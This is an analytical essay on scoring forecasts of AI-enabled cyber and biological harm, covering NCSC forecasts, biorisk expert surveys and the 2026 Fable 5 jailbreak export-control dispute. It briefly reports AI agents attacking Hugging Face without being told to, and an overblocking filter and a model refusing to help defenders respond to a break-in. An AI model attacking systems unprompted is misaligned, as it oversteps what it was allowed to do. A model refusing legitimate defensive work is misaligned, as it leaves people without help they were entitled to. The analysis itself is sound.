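The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, a method from meteorology named after Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster says every January that there is an 80% chance of a certain kind of attack that year, and the first attack comes in the third year. The forecaster scores 0.64 (0.8 squared) in each of the first two years and 0.04 (0.2 squared) in the third, an average of 0.44. The table compares this alarmist with two other forecasters.

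| Chance given each year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average | Score for "at least one attack within three years" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

On the yearly questions, the alarmist does worse than the sceptic who said 10%, and much worse than someone tossing a coin. The order is reversed in the last column. The alarmist gave an 80% chance of an attack in each year that started without one. That leaves only a 0.8% chance of three quiet years, which implies a 99.2% chance of an attack by the end of year three. The sceptic's figures imply only 27%.

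Predicting harm too early is a different mistake from predicting harm that never comes, and how much it matters depends on who acts on the forecast. An insurer selling one-year policies would have overcharged for two years by acting on the alarmist's forecast, while a company that needed three years to rebuild its network would have benefited from it. But unless a forecast gives a date by which the harm will occur, the forecaster can always claim to be early rather than wrong.

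A survey can't be scored this way if it only counts how many people expect an event. In BlackBerry's survey, 51% of respondents expected a successful attack credited to ChatGPT within a year. If they each thought it more likely than not, and the other 49% thought it less likely than not, the average probability could have been anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. Pollsters who want a group's average probability have to ask each person for a probability.

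### Two British forecasts, marked

Europol's 2023 warning that crime would become "easier than ever" for beginners gave no date or amount, so nobody can score it. On January 24, 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the part of British intelligence that advises on computer security, published a forecast that can be at least partly scored. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* covered the next two years and used the British government's standard scale of probability terms.

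The table scores three of its main judgements, using the middle of each range.

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years | 97.5% ("almost certainly") | Yes | 0.00 |
| More advanced uses of AI arrive before 2025 | 30% ("unlikely") | No | 0.09 |
| More sophisticated uses stay with attackers who have good training data, expertise and resources | 85% ("highly likely") | No | 0.72 |

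The average is 0.27, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything, but three forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster by.

The first forecast was easy to meet, because any increase would confirm it. The NCSC later said, in almost the same words as its forecast, that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and heighten the impact of attacks. The break-ins carried out through Claude in 2025 are better evidence, because the report of them doesn't come from the forecaster. The NCSC had also written that more numerous and more damaging attacks would "indicate" that attackers were using AI effectively, but this is a poor test because attacks can increase for many other reasons.

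The NCSC defined its probabilities carefully but not the events they applied to, so the third score depends on what counts as a "sophisticated" use of AI. The hacker who extorted organisations through Claude Code in 2025 used an ordinary commercial product and, as far as anyone knows, had no special training data. If that counts as sophisticated, the forecast failed. If only the Chinese espionage campaign counts, the forecast held, its score falls to 0.02 and the average falls to 0.04.

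The NCSC forecast's underlying mistake was about how attackers would get capable AI. The NCSC thought that training AI on good data would remain crucial until 2025, which would have favoured rich states. Instead, companies released general-purpose coding agents that anyone could rent. The NCSC did assume no "significant breakthrough in transformative AI", but its example of such a breakthrough was a system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. The agents of 2025 fell well short of that, so the assumption doesn't excuse the mistake.

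The forecast was specific enough for NCSC to correct. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which NCSC published in May 2025, called it "almost certain" that most groups other than the most capable states would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Anthropic disclosed the extortion case three months later.

In the second forecast, the NCSC also wrote that skilled criminals were "highly likely" to focus on getting around models' safeguards and to sell the results as a service. The sellers of Xanthorox did this, although many other criminals preferred uncensored models that needed no jailbreak.

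The same forecast called fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely" up to 2027 and predicted that skilled attackers would stay involved. That prediction looked weaker by December 2026. Agents had spent weeks breaking into online shops on fewer than 100 characters of instructions, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Whether either attack was "advanced" is debatable, and the forecast's "to 2027" could mean the start or end of that year.

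A warning about jailbreaks could avoid most of these problems by specifying an event, a threshold, a deadline and who will decide whether it happened. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance that, by December 31, 2027, a court or government will find that an attacker caused losses of more than $10 million using help that a commercial model had first refused. The numbers are only an illustration. The forecaster would still have to name a panel in advance, and accept its verdict, to settle whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the jailbreak.

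### Experts who were too slow and too fast

Even a precise forecast of the worst harms is hard to score, because the events are so rare. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for 2028, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

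If no such epidemic happens in 2028, a person who said 0.3% and a person who said 1.5% will both have a Brier score of almost zero. One year's result can't show whose forecast was better, even though one of them thinks the danger is five times as great. The institute's questions about what AI would be able to do are more useful because they can be answered sooner.

On those questions, the experts underestimated the pace of progress. Most participants thought that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Models had therefore crossed the threshold before the paper on the study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, came out. Anyone who had planned around the median answer would have expected at least five more years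 to prepare.

The institute also asked forecasters to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial, in which novices with chatbots did no better than those with only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues found in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that this time the forecasters had overestimated how much chatbots would help.

| | Novices with the internet only | Novices with the internet and chatbots |
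|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual share who completed the three main tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts even though they knew the work best, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, though, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

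The two results are consistent if passing a written test and working in a laboratory are different abilities. Experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on written tests and overestimated how much that would help people in the laboratory. A warning that AI "can help make a virus" covers both abilities, so the part about written tests can come true years before the part about laboratory work.

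The forecasters also didn't overreact to the surprise. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected only 7% of novices with chatbots to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial. But Parry and colleagues report that the forecasters would put the risk at 0.7% if 25% succeeded with chatbots and 5% without. When forecasters say in advance which result would change their minds, and by how much, it is harder for them to explain that result away.

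### What two quiet years were worth

Two years without an event are weak evidence about whether it is coming. Even an event with a 50% chance of happening each year has a 25% chance of not happening for two years. That calculation assumes the chance stays the same, which was untrue of hacking. The chatbots of 2023 could write a script but couldn't yet spend a night trying to break into a server.

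Anyone who took the calm of 2023 and 2024 as proof of safety was proved wrong by 2026. Miessler's ledger lists no attacks before 2025 in which AI did attack work itself, but dozens in 2026. Many of the 2026 attackers used old flaws and default passwords, which a company could have fixed during the quiet years.

Most of the reassuring reports from that time were more careful than this. Google's January 2025 conclusion that AI was "not yet" a game-changer for hackers fairly described what its analysts had seen, but by November it was out of date as a guide to the future.

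Doubters who explained what was limiting harm did better than those who only pointed to its absence. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that propagandists were short of readers held up, as did the December 2023 essay's point that capable adversaries could turn to models without safeguards. Neither argument implied that AI-assisted crime would stay rare. Readers could use both to identify changes to watch for, such as cheaper ways to reach an audience or better open-weight models.

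There is still no known biological attack that a chatbot helped with. The same caution applies to this absence of known attacks, particularly now that the models are much stronger than those in the 2025 trial.

### When an unlikely harm is worth a precaution

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. This assumes that the precaution works perfectly. If it only lowers the risk, the reduction in probability replaces the full probability in the calculation.

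In the biology forecasts, for example, the experts considered a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a large epidemic in that world was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if closed models had safeguards against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that drop of 0.85 percentage points means 850 fewer expected deaths a year. If governments would pay $1 million to prevent a death, the two measures together would be worth up to $850 million a year. The Forecasting Research Institute combined the measures in this estimate, so it doesn't show how much the jailbreak safeguards would achieve alone.

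Yet the precaution would usually look wasted. If the chance of an epidemic is 1.25% a year, there is an 88% chance of no epidemic in ten years even if nobody does anything. After a decade of spending, people would probably have seen no disaster, just as they would if the warning had been baseless. The decision to spend the money has to be judged on what people knew when they made it.

False alarms can also do harm that the formula leaves out, because people who have heard several may ignore the next warning. The best evidence comes from tornado warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, went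 with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn gave people advice on whether to salt roads before a possible frost, then asked them to decide. People followed the advice less when it had often been wrong. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, but telling people the probability of frost led them to follow the advice more and make better decisions.

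AI warnings are rarer than tornado warnings and come with no siren, and people can argue for years about whether one came true. These differences could make the problem worse or better. Still, the frost experiment supports giving a probability. Someone told that an event has a 20% chance of happening has no reason to feel cheated when it doesn't.

### The Fable 5 export control

In June 2026 the US government acted on a warning about a jailbreak that wasn't known to have hurt anyone. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12 the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone.

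David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, gave the fullest defence. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a partner trusted by both sides had reported the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a senior White House official had told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

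The order may have had another motive. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. This would help explain why the order covered Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to break and was available only to selected partners. Anthropic said the White House hadn't mentioned Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak.

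Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear process set out in law. It wrote that no leading company could release a new model if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall.

Dozens of security experts agreed with Anthropic and signed an open letter calling to "Free Fable", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They wrote that models of this class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order left out a comparable OpenAI model. Senator Mark Warner, who thought export limits on AI might sometimes be justified, questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had played a part in the order.

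On the Luta Security site, Katie Moussouris predicted that the Fable order would hurt defenders and do nothing to stop attackers, who would have open models of similar ability within months. She had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms exports, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered people who report flaws or respond to attacks, and she spent years helping to negotiate exemptions.

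By the formula, the order is hard to justify on the published evidence. Other available models could do the same work, so for this technique, making Fable unavailable barely reduced the chance of a serious attack. The order also left users without Fable for 18 days, and Anthropic said it had deployed the product to hundreds of millions of people.

The officials' best argument is that on June 12 they couldn't be sure the bypass was narrow. Someone had found it within three days of the release, so a broader one might have followed, and a short pause to find out could have been a reasonable precaution. But running the same requests on other models is a quick check, and the government could have asked for it before cutting off every foreign user. Strong evidence that China had access to Mythos would strengthen the officials' case, but they haven't published any.

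According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the rest of the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to its most powerful models and to tell them about significant jailbreaks. Bove called the result a "fragile truce" and pointed out that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, had good reason to want the dispute settled.

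*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard such a control is to sustain while similar models are available elsewhere. That probably explains part of the reversal, but the government obtained new safeguards and closer cooperation before lifting the control. It also kept using its influence in other ways. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that OpenAI had been asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

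Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong about the first point if blocking the technique counts as a fix, but right that the model would become worse for defenders. Anthropic conceded that the new filter blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". In July, a commercial model similarly refused to help Hugging Face respond to a break-in.

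The dispute also eroded some trust. If officials find a jailbreak that unlocks a model's most dangerous abilities, they will have to persuade many of the experts who signed the letter that this time is different. Anthropic's proposed severity scale could help, since it would have given the Amazon finding a low score for capability gain. But the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would rate, so governments will need their own testers to check the scores.
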